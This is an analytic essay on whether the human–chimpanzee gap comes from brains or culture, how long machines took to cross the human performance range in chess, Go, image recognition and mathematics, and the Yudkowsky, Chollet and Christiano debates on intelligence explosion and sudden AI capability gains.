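Chimpanzees appear able to learn skills from others that they could not have invented themselves, which many researchers until recently thought only humans could do. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave 66 chimpanzees a machine that released peanuts if the user fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. In three months none worked it out. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill after seeing it done.

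In the same year Alice Bridges and colleagues reported a similar result in bumblebees. The bees had to move one tab out of the way, for no reward, before they could push a second tab to reach sugar water. Untrained bees never managed this on their own, but about a third of those paired with a trained bee did. Another team found that chimpanzee populations with recent genetic links tend to share their most complicated tool sets, as we would expect if migrating chimpanzees had brought the techniques with them.

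These results remove one supposed dividing line between humans and chimpanzees, but they don't show that chimpanzee culture accumulates the way human culture does, since two or three steps is very little. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe an experiment with a puzzle box that had three stages of increasing difficulty. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages from others, but only children aged three and four reached the third. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman suggested in 2024 that human culture is special because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. In terms of the arithmetic above, chimpanzee culture may accumulate but soon level off.

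### Comparing a person or a civilisation

When Yudkowsky contrasts humans with other animals, he mentions space shuttles and Nobel Prizes. If culture explains most of the gap, he is comparing a civilisation with an animal. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for more than 95 percent of that time nobody farmed. A comparison based on spacecraft would have shown no difference between humans and chimpanzees 50,000 years ago.

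People 40,000 years ago probably weren't much less capable than we are. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses marks that hunter-gatherers in Central Europe made on objects. Sequences of these marks could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of writing that appeared in Mesopotamia some 35,000 years later. Nobody knows what the marks meant, or whether they meant anything very complicated. But if the people who made them already had the necessary brains, most of the change since then is due to culture.

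The comparison is fairer when both species grow up in the same culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua was ahead of him at first in some ways, such as obeying spoken requests, but she never learned to say a word. Donald began to imitate her food barks. The bonobo and the child who learned language together also diverged. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. Two pairs are a small sample, but like the test scores of other apes raised by people, they suggest that human culture helps an ape but leaves it far short of human abilities.

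Someone who defines intelligence by what all humans share can also reply that a society of the least able humans would still far outdo a society of chimpanzees. This is plausible if "least able" means the lower end of normal development. It would not hold for people whose disabilities prevent them from speaking or looking after themselves, but a capacity can be typical of a species without every individual having it.

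How well such a society would do depends on what it started with and how long it had. Henrich imagines dropping fifty people and fifty capuchin monkeys into an African forest without equipment, and bets that more of the monkeys would be alive after two years. He may well be right, and chimpanzees would do better still. If any of the humans survived, they should pull ahead over many generations. The closest thing to evidence comes from Nicaragua, where new schools brought hundreds of deaf children together from the late 1970s. Their teachers had little success teaching them Spanish, but the children developed a sign language of their own, and younger pupils made its grammar richer. They started with food, buildings and hearing adults around them, but nobody had given them the language, and no group of apes has developed anything like it.

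The best answer to the cultural objection is that the capacity for culture may itself be the species-typical trait the definition is meant to identify. Nearly every child has it, and no chimpanzee has much of it. The definition would then survive, but it would describe something different from what most people picture as intelligence. It would be less about solving problems alone and more about learning other people's solutions, improving them a little and passing them on. Franklin's men did not lack intelligence by that standard, even though they failed to learn from the Netsilik.

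### What evidence could settle

Experiments could test whether the gap comes from capacity or relational thought. Researchers could vary how many items a chimpanzee has to remember while keeping the relation the same, and then vary the relation while keeping the number the same. If failures depend on the number of items, Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, and if they depend on the kind of relation, Penn and colleagues are. The main obstacle is that nobody has a good way to measure information capacity across species, as Cantlon and Piantadosi admit. Without one, researchers can too easily explain any failure afterwards as a lack of capacity.

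Archaeologists could date the use of fire, food processing and complicated tools more precisely and compare those dates with when skulls grew larger, which would show whether know-how or brains tended to come first. Geneticists could find out what other human-specific genes do. The most direct tests would be to raise many apes as the Kelloggs raised Gua, or to let monkeys with human brain genes grow up, but there are strong ethical reasons not to do either.

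No experiment will determine what percentage of the gap is due to brains and what percentage is due to culture. Suppose human brains let us learn three times as much as a chimpanzee from each lesson, and human culture provides ten times as many lessons. We would then learn thirty times as much as a chimpanzee. Our brains alone would let us learn three times as much, and the extra lessons alone ten times as much, but there is no correct way to divide the thirty between them, just as there is no correct way to divide a field's area between its length and its width.

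## How wide the human range is for machines

Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein places an ordinary person very close to Einstein, which implies that a machine that reaches the ordinary person's level should pass Einstein almost at once. Scott Alexander illustrated this on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017 with made-up dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, most people would expect it to match an average person around 2040 and Einstein around 2050. On Yudkowsky's view, it might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

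The human range on a task is the span from the weakest to the strongest human performance. Machines have now crossed this range on several tasks, so we can compare the forecast with what happened.

### Four ways to measure the distance

There are at least four ways to measure how far apart two minds are: by brain design, evolutionary time, performance on tasks, and the effort it takes to get a machine from one level to the other.

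Human brains share one layout but differ in size. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a range of 450. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, so the smallest brain in the sample was 550 cubic centimetres larger than the largest chimpanzee brain.

Humans are even closer to each other in evolutionary time, since any two living people have common ancestors far more recent than those we share with chimpanzees.

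People's performance can differ greatly. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, mentions one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. That year, a third of the entrants scored zero, as a chimpanzee would have, and someone scored 100.

Even on a single measure, whether chimpanzees are closer to mice or to humans can depend on how we compare the scores. The encephalization quotient compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and humans score three times as high as chimpanzees, so chimpanzees are closer to humans if we divide the scores. If we subtract them instead, chimpanzees are closer to mice, because they score two points above mice and five below humans.

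Yudkowsky bases his forecast of how much effort it takes to build machines mainly on brain design. But a chess beginner and the world champion have the same kind of brain, and engineers still took half a century to get machines from the beginner's level to the champion's.

### Half a century of chess

Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program played at about 800 in 1957, and the program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.

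AI Impacts collected similar dates for other tasks:

| Task | Machines match weak or untrained humans | Machines match top humans | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Naming what is in a photograph | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The chess figure for 1957 comes from an unsourced chart. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* bases its assessment of the early draughts program partly on the rise in IBM's share price when shareholders saw it play. For StarCraft, a war video game, Korzekwa (2020) relied on conversations with people who write programs to play it. The machine that marks the end of the StarCraft crossing beat a strong professional rather than the world champion,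 and it was playing the game's sequel. Still, even if the dates were off by ten years, the crossing would have taken more than two decades in each of the board games.

Chess programs improved at a steady pace. They gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best had a rating of 3558. The later ratings come largely from computers playing each other, so the comparison is rough. Progress doesn't seem to have sped up or slowed down as programs passed the best humans. They took decades to cross the human range because it is more than 2,000 points wide.

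A commenter on Alexander's post suggested why the pace was so even. Early programs searched ahead through possible moves, and each extra half-move (a move by one side) multiplied the work. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, but a good search method can skip so many that the work grows only about sixfold. If computers double in speed every two years, a sixfold gain takes about five years. Tests with the chess machine Belle around 1980 suggested that an extra half-move added roughly 200 points, which comes to 40 points a year. This estimate matches the real figure partly by luck, since programmers also found better methods, but it shows how exponential growth in computing can produce slow, steady progress in play.

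Chess programs had almost no subhuman stage, since the first complete one already played like a beginner. This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's drawing. But the programmers had given the program things a chimpanzee lacks, such as the rules, the aim of the game and a description of the board. We can therefore use the history of chess programs to judge how far apart human players are, but not how far a chimpanzee is from a human.

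Progress in Go was less even. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and puts programs ahead of beginners by 1987. Programs then improved slowly for years. But AlphaGo took only about six months to go from the first win over a professional without a handicap to beating Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Someone who started watching in 2015 would have thought the human range was very narrow.

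Image recognition fits Yudkowsky's forecast best. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five untrained people, whose median error rate was 19 percent. The better of two trained annotators had an error rate of 5.1 percent. Programs took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level, with an error rate of 15.3 percent in 2012, and three more years to get down to 4.5 percent. But hardly anybody practises this task for years, so programs have not been compared with anyone as practised at it as Carlsen is at chess.

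The list probably leans towards slow crossings, because people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. Nobody organised one for addition after 1945, when the computer ENIAC could add 5,000 times a second. For other tasks, the list lacks the start of the crossing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers sometimes test programs only against experts. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, programs that look for this eye disease in photographs began just below expert level but took about ten years to reach it.

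### Alexander's puzzle

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's forecast convincing and had used Go to support it. After seeing Grace's dates, he wondered why, if people are so alike, machines took so long to get from the level of the worst humans to that of the best.

One of his answers is that evolution built our brains for other things. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of operations per second. Similarly, a person whose brain can work out where a ball will land may be unable to multiply two two-digit numbers. Bad chess players might be using a tiny part of their brain's power, and good ones much more.

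Alexander saw that driving was a problem for this answer. Driving depends on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. They got past this stage slowly. In 2004 the best robot car covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert race, and only some two decades later could Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, report fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

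Another answer is that machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, and their overall performance averages out in between. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any human but may be confused by ice or an animal on the road. This also explains why progress slows near the top. A weak chess program can win games with its strengths, such as spotting short combinations, but once a program is strong, its losses come from its remaining weaknesses. Alexander still found it odd that the average lands within the human range so often, but this is less odd if people mostly compare themselves with machines in those cases.

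Finally, the human range might be huge. Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is five times the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot. Whale sizes show a similar pattern, since two kinds of blue whale can differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. Alexander found this explanation shocking but could think of no better one. He invented the numbers, though, and nobody has a test that could provide real ones.

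### The broken rocket car

Grace (2015) thinks there is much less to explain, because similar brains were never a good reason to expect similar performance. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace imagines a yard of rocket cars that look the same, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a car at home might conclude that once it reaches two miles an hour, like the slowest rocket car, it will soon be as fast as the rest.

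But the slow rocket car is slow because its fuel tank is broken. It has nearly all the design of a fast one, and a mechanic could repair it in an afternoon, whereas the home-made car might need another two centuries of invention to go as fast. Similarly, a person with a severe cognitive impairment has a brain with almost the same design as a genius's, but a machine that performs equally badly lacks that design. Grace's extreme example is a dead brain, which closely resembles a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, but that didn't mean it was about to pass living humans.

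Harmful mutations keep arising, so people would differ in ability whether minds were easy or nearly impossible to improve. AI Impacts concludes that we can learn very little from variation between humans about how fast AI will progress.

This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's inference, and it fits the genetic evidence that thousands of small defects affect intelligence. It removes one reason for thinking the human range is narrow for machines, but it does not show that the range is wide. A machine may also sometimes be like the broken rocket car, with one fault holding back an otherwise good design.

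### Learning speed and learned skill

Most people who would lose to Carlsen at chess would lose because they haven't played much, not because something is wrong with them. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Matthew Barnett argues that Grace and Yudkowsky are partly talking past each other, because one can compare people by how well they do something or by how well they can learn it. A mouse couldn't learn chess at all, but Barnett thinks that people with the same background and motivation learn new things at roughly similar rates, and that most people could learn most of what the best can.

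Some evidence supports this. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed widely used IQ tests, compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities with a true zero, such as running speed. The best were usually only two or three times as good. But in chess, the Elo formula predicts that Magnus Carlsen would score about 160,000 points for every point a beginner scores. Practice can turn a modest difference in underlying abilities into an enormous difference in results, and so can a game in which the slightly better player nearly always wins.

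But the rates are not equal, as the Polgár sisters' different results at chess suggest. Barnett accepts that some people can't learn calculus even after years of trying, and, like Grace, explains this by saying that some part is broken. I find this less convincing near the top of the range, where it would mean that nearly every grandmaster has a broken part that works in Carlsen. A better description is that the other grandmasters have thousands of slightly worse settings.

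The distinction between skill and learning efficiency is more useful for machines. Barnett notes that AlphaGo needed about a hundred million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, who had played perhaps 50,000. By that count AlphaGo learned far less efficiently than an amateur, though it played far better. But computers can play very fast. In 2017 AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with random chess moves, played against itself on thousands of chips, and overtook the best existing chess program in about four hours. Engineers had taken 49 years to find methods that brought chess programs across the human range. AlphaZero already had a good method for learning by itself and only needed to run it, so it crossed the same range within those four hours.

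### GPT-4 and the missing Einstein

In 2023 someone on the forum LessWrong applied Yudkowsky's line to language models, which are programs that learn by predicting text. The writer assumed that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was roughly at chimpanzee level, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already above the village idiot. The long stretch from chimpanzee to village idiot would then have taken four years, and an AI at Einstein's level should follow within about a year. The writer thought this very unlikely, and asked whether Yudkowsky was wrong.

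No such AI appeared within a year. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which solved about 12 percent of the problems on an exam that American schoolchildren take to qualify for the national mathematical olympiad. Yudkowsky had already said in 2023 that GPT-4 was staying in a strange, nearly human region for longer than he had pictured.

Some readers rejected the premise. GPT-2 could write English sentences, which no chimpanzee can, but it could not climb a tree or look for food. GPT-4 knew more than any village idiot but could not walk. Another reader replied that this was like calling a dolphin stupid because it can't climb trees. Yudkowsky's defenders have a point, because a forecast about general intelligence does not fail if the machine was never at the supposed starting level. But unless we can say where GPT-2 and GPT-4 belong on the line, we can't use it to predict when the next machine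 will reach Einstein's level.

### From word problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The forecast is easier to test on one subject. Mathematics is a good choice because people have tested language models on problems at every level, from primary school to the frontier of research.

- In October 2021 OpenAI's best system solved 55 percent of a set of school word problems. A small group of children aged nine to twelve solved 60 percent of the same problems.
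- In March 2023 GPT-4 solved 92 percent of such problems. Researchers found soon afterwards that it got only 59 percent of multiplications right when both numbers had three digits.
- In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 74 percent of the problems in the qualifying exam on which GPT-4o had managed 12.
- In July 2025 models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal threshold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the first AI systems to do so, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025). About 8 percent of the human contestants win gold, as Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, point out.
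- In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's Olympiad problems, as reported in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.
- In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.
- On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found by working with the company's model Claude.

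The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, was probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed a day later that several checking programs had accepted the proof.

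AI moved through the last part of the human range in mathematics very quickly. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to questions posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, as AI's greatest successes in the subject. That same month, Claude proved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of a request about the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* correctly said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. The hypothesis was proved three months later. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) now describes the leading systems as superhuman at solving open problems.

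Machines went from the word problems of 2021 to the Riemann hypothesis in about five years, a tenth of the time that chess took. The span is a little under eight years if we start with GPT-2, which could do almost no arithmetic, and 65 years, longer than chess, if we start with Slagle's calculus program of 1961. I think the later start is fairer because Slagle's program could not have read a word problem, although a chess program of 1957 could not do anything except play chess either.

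Differences in funding also make the comparison difficult. A few small teams wrote the early chess programs, while AI companies have spent many billions of dollars on language models. A field that hires a hundred times as many people may cross an equally wide range in far fewer years. If we measured the human range by the work needed to cross it rather than the time, it might look as wide in mathematics as in chess.

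Even on the most favourable dates, the 2023 forecast was wrong about the relative length of the two stages. GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years and eight months after GPT-4. Under the forecast, the second stage should have taken a small fraction of the time the first did, but it took nearly as long. Expecting mathematics to repeat the history of chess would have been a much bigger mistake, because on that timeline no AI would yet be able to win an Olympiad medal.

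The jump in 2024 looks like the repair of a broken rocket car. OpenAI achieved it largely by teaching a model to work through a problem before answering, and the model probably already had much of the knowledge it needed. GPT-4 had trouble with multiplication even though it could solve nearly every school word problem, as Alexander's answer about uneven abilities would lead us to expect.

### Narrow for some tasks, wide for others

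The human range is narrow for every task when measured by brain design or evolutionary time. The range in performance is wide for skills that take years to learn, such as chess and research mathematics, and much narrower for abilities that nearly everyone picks up without lessons, such as telling a dog from a chair.

How wide the human range is for machines depends on the task. Machines took about half a century to cross it in chess and three years with photographs, while language models took about five years in mathematics. One likely reason is that programmers had to work out most improvements to early chess programs themselves, while later systems learned from examples or from their own attempts. AI Impacts warns that its old crossing times may be a poor guide when machines improve in a new way, and they were a poor guide in mathematics. This is a reason to expect faster crossings in future,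 at least where a machine can check its own answers, as it can with a proof in Lean.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Progress could also be slower, because AI experiments take longer to check than mathematical proofs.

Housework is closer to what Yudkowsky drew. Almost any adult can fold a towel, and the best folder in the world is perhaps a few times as fast as a clumsy one. In 2010 a robot at Berkeley needed nearly 25 minutes per towel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil is right, robots will have taken at least 17 years to reach the bottom of the human range, and they may need only one or two more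 to reach the top.

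## What the human–chimpanzee gap is taken to show about machines

How soon machines pass the best humans depends partly on how much humans differ in ability. To guess what machines could do after that, people often look at the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the one case in which a species far outdid its nearest relatives. They have drawn three conclusions from it: that intelligence gives power, that small changes to a mind can bring sudden leaps in ability, and that machines could one day have the same relation to us that we have to chimpanzees. A person can accept any one of these conclusions and reject the other two.

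### Whether intelligence gives power

Humans have far more influence over the future of chimpanzees than chimpanzees do. Yudkowsky thinks this is because we are more intelligent, and he infers that a machine much more intelligent than us would also be much more powerful.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued the reverse in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until the latest version is far more intelligent than humans. Chollet reasoned that if brains decided how much someone could achieve, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he saw no reason to expect a machine with a superhuman brain to do so.

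A study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in the 1920s seems to support Chollet. Terman followed about 1,500 Californian children, most of them with IQs above 135. None won a Nobel Prize, but two boys who had scored too low to be included, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize for physics. This is weak evidence, though, because Nobel Prizes are so rare. If one American in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science, and Terman's children had a hundred times the usual chance, we would expect only 0.15 winners among 1,500 of them.

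In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that Einstein's life can't show what a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's would achieve, because Einstein's brain was neither. He also asked why, if Chollet's reasoning is sound, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't prove that no human can walk on the Moon.

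Chollet compared people with other people, while Yudkowsky compared species. Both could be right about their own evidence, because intelligence can be weakly linked to success among people and very strongly linked to it over a wider range. Suppose success is the sum of ability and everything else, such as luck, money and upbringing. If the standard deviation among people is 1 unit for ability and 3 units for everything else, ability explains only a tenth of the variance in success, 1 ÷ (1 + 9), and many brilliant people don't succeed. A mind 30 units above average in ability would still outdo practically everyone, since nobody's circumstances are ten standard deviations better than average. This assumes that each extra unit of ability adds the same amount of success far outside the human range. Chollet's evidence can't show whether it does, because it all comes from inside that range.

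Machines are clearly not bound by the limits of human ability. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of Go, and after three days of playing against itself it could beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. As Yudkowsky points out, no human could have reinvented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the world's best players. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can practise it millions of times inexpensively. Anyone who wants power over the world has to deal with other people and wait for the results of their actions, often with only one try.

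Chollet had a better argument that does not rely on IQ. He argued that a brain achieves little without a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI, so a single AI could not build a better one by itself. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, yet humans far outdid them. He also cited Garry Kasparov's chess game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Kasparov won, so many brains working together do not always beat one. Still, Kasparov had grown up studying other people's games, so his win does not show what a brain can do without a culture.

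Chollet went on to deny that general intelligence exists at all, citing a theorem which says that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought it irrelevant, and explained why with a rule for predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

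After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives 151/227, or about 67 percent. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73 percent. But if heads and tails alternate, its estimate stays close to 50 percent, while a person soon spots the pattern. People are therefore more general than the rule. Neither would beat chance in a universe without patterns, but ours has patterns. I think this fully answers the theorem, though not Chollet's point about culture.

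Another objection is that humans and chimpanzees are only one pair of species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post written partly in response to Yudkowsky's reply, considers other pairs. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but they don't dominate the leopards, which sometimes kill them. If more intelligence always meant more power, we would expect the cleverest animal in a region to generally control the rest, but we see this only with humans.

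Humans had their intelligence long before they had most of their power. The writer David Chapman, quoted by one reader of the post, says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That is an exaggeration, since people with fire and spears had already spread over most of the world. *The intelligence explosion revisited* therefore distinguishes intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems using technology and other aids. Techne has grown enormously over recorded history, while human intelligence has hardly changed. Techne also varies more between people than intelligence does, which the paper gives as a reason to expect machines to overtake us in it gradually.

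Yudkowsky's inference depends on the species baseline, which defines intelligence by what humans in general can do and other animals cannot. If intelligence means IQ instead, we have no reason to treat the gap as evidence about it, because IQ tests don't compare species. The species baseline makes it almost true by definition that intelligence gave humans their power, but we still don't know which of these abilities was responsible. If the crucial one was sharing know-how, a machine that was only better at puzzles might gain little power, while a thousand copies of a machine that could instantly share whatever each one learned might gain a great deal, even if no copy was cleverer than a person.

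### Whether small changes can bring sudden leaps

The argument that AI could improve very suddenly has four steps:

1. Chimpanzee and human brains have mostly the same parts, and evolution had only a few million years to make them different.
2. Humans can nevertheless do vastly more.
3. So a fairly small change to the design of a mind can make it vastly more capable.
4. So an AI could make a similar leap, perhaps from one version to the next.

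In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of *k* new ones. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if *k* is above 1. Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until they stopped the reaction. If each improvement that an AI made to itself led to slightly more than one further improvement, its progress could keep growing in the same way. The comparison does not establish that AI has such a threshold.

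Yudkowsky turned to the growth of the human brain for evidence about minds. The energy the brain uses could go to the immune system or muscles instead. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, natural selection should favour a smaller brain and the use of the saved energy elsewhere in the body, much as people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on electricity when they buy more efficient bulbs.

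Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of our ancestors' brains that better brain design made extra brain tissue more valuable, not less. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Better design and bigger brains could then have reinforced each other. By Yudkowsky's figures, brains grew only about fourfold from ape to human, not a hundredfold. Nor did each new stage take evolution ten times as long as the one before. He infers that improving a mind doesn't keep getting drastically harder, at least up to our level. Natural selection also acted on brains from outside with fairly steady pressure, whereas an AI that improved itself would get better at making further improvements.

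But brains could have grown for other reasons. If cooking and stone tools made food easier to digest, our ancestors could have supported larger brains even if those brains worked no better than before. Or people may have needed bigger brains mainly to outwit neighbours whose brains were also growing. A slightly cleverer schemer could then have had many more children without being much better at anything else, so a large evolutionary advantage need not mean a large gain in ability. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the two can differ, and gives the example of von Neumann, who had only one child. He also concedes that we can learn very little from fossils about how much ability a given amount of extra brain provides.

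Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, accepts that humans improved suddenly but doubts that AI will. In a 2018 argument that Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he says that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, which takes rather different skills from technology or science. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology may have been available for a long time without being favoured. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even when their group gains a lot. Once conditions changed and these skills began to help with survival and reproduction, they could improve very fast.

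The oil content of the Illinois maize, for example, rose because breeders started selecting for it. A historian who saw only the oil content of the kernels might think the maize had crossed some mysterious threshold.

AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early and make fairly smooth progress. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be much faster than recent growth, which has taken more than 20 years to double the world economy.

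Ngo separates this argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and Ngo gave this 50 percent confidence. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI, which Ngo put at 30 percent. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent. Ngo stresses that these percentages are very rough guesses.

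Ngo suggests that culture may not be much use to chimpanzees because they copy badly, or that it may be too complicated for them to learn. Slightly better copying lets skills last much longer, so culture could become valuable quite abruptly as other abilities improve, and something similar could happen to AI.

Developers can also overlook good ideas. Many researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. OpenAI's o1 is a more recent example. Developers had been trying to make models useful all along, yet they still got a large jump in mathematical performance when they taught one to reason at length. The jump was bigger than Christiano's argument would suggest, but it had a precedent, because researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when they write out their steps.

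Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that evolution produced humans without optimizing for them, by adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape. He concluded that some small changes must make a mind far more general, and that developers could come across one whether or not evolution had been optimizing for it. He also pointed out that no chimpanzee has a spaceship that gets a tenth of the way to the Moon. This is a good argument that such leaps are possible, but it does not show that developers will make one in a single step. Natural selection did not favor preserving partly general minds, whereas developers can build and sell partly general systems, and so far they have. For years, language models were useful for some jobs and hopeless at others, and companies sold them at every stage, which is closer to what Christiano expected.

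### Whether culture was a one-time gain

The cultural explanation of the gap gives another reason to doubt that machines will repeat our leap. Our ancestors couldn't build up much culture until they were good at learning from each other, but they had little reason to become good at it while there was so little culture to learn. A language model doesn't face this problem, because its training text already contains much of what humans have written down. If the leap came from gaining access to other people's knowledge, machines have already made it.

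In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope opposes a related argument. A "sharp left turn" is when an AI suddenly starts learning much faster than its training can teach it. People who expect one note that evolution took millions of years to build human learners, who then achieved far more in a few thousand years than evolution had built into them. Pope objects that before culture, most of what an animal had learned died with it. Culture let humans keep that knowledge, whereas AI developers have always been able to keep what a model learns and build on it.

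In 2013, Yudkowsky had considered the idea of a one-time gain. He argued that culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees probably wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. He also suggested that humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold. We can talk and write, but we can't copy a complete skill into someone else's head or make a thousand Einsteins who read each other's minds, and an AI might be able to do both.

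He then raised the objection that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter much more than going from a little to a lot. He replied that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, even though it only improved an ability people already had. The example is less convincing than it looks, because the gains from printing also depended on everything people had invented by then.

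In the simple model of accumulating techniques, a group that passes on 99 percent of its techniques increases its total by 1 percent per generation. With perfect copying, the total would grow by 2 percent. So once a group is past the threshold, perfect copying only doubles its growth rate, which supports the view that culture is a one-time gain. But a human generation lasts about 25 years, so at 1 percent the total takes roughly 1,700 years to double. If machines needed only a day to learn everything earlier machines knew and add 2 percent, their total would double in 35 days.

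Nobody knows whether machines could invent things at that rate, since many inventions need slow experiments in the physical world. The calculation shows only that a difference in speed can matter as much as a new kind of ability. A model's training text also doesn't set a limit on what it can find out, which could include things that aren't in any library, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

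This debate doesn't depend on defining intelligence by the gap between species. Someone who uses "intelligence" only for IQ can still ask how fast brains evolved and what evolution was selecting for. Defining intelligence by the species gap also doesn't make a sudden leap any more likely, because we can't learn from a definition how many steps there were between an ape and a human, or how many a machine will need.

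### Whether machines could stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees

In the 2018 interview that MIRI published, Yudkowsky imagined an AI so much better than us at almost everything that humans would contribute about as much to its economy as chimpanzees do to ours. The argument is that a large gap opened between chimpanzees and humans, that human minds are nowhere near the best possible, and that another large gap could therefore open above us. It is plausible that human minds are far from the best possible, since evolution did not shape our brains for mathematics or for designing computers.

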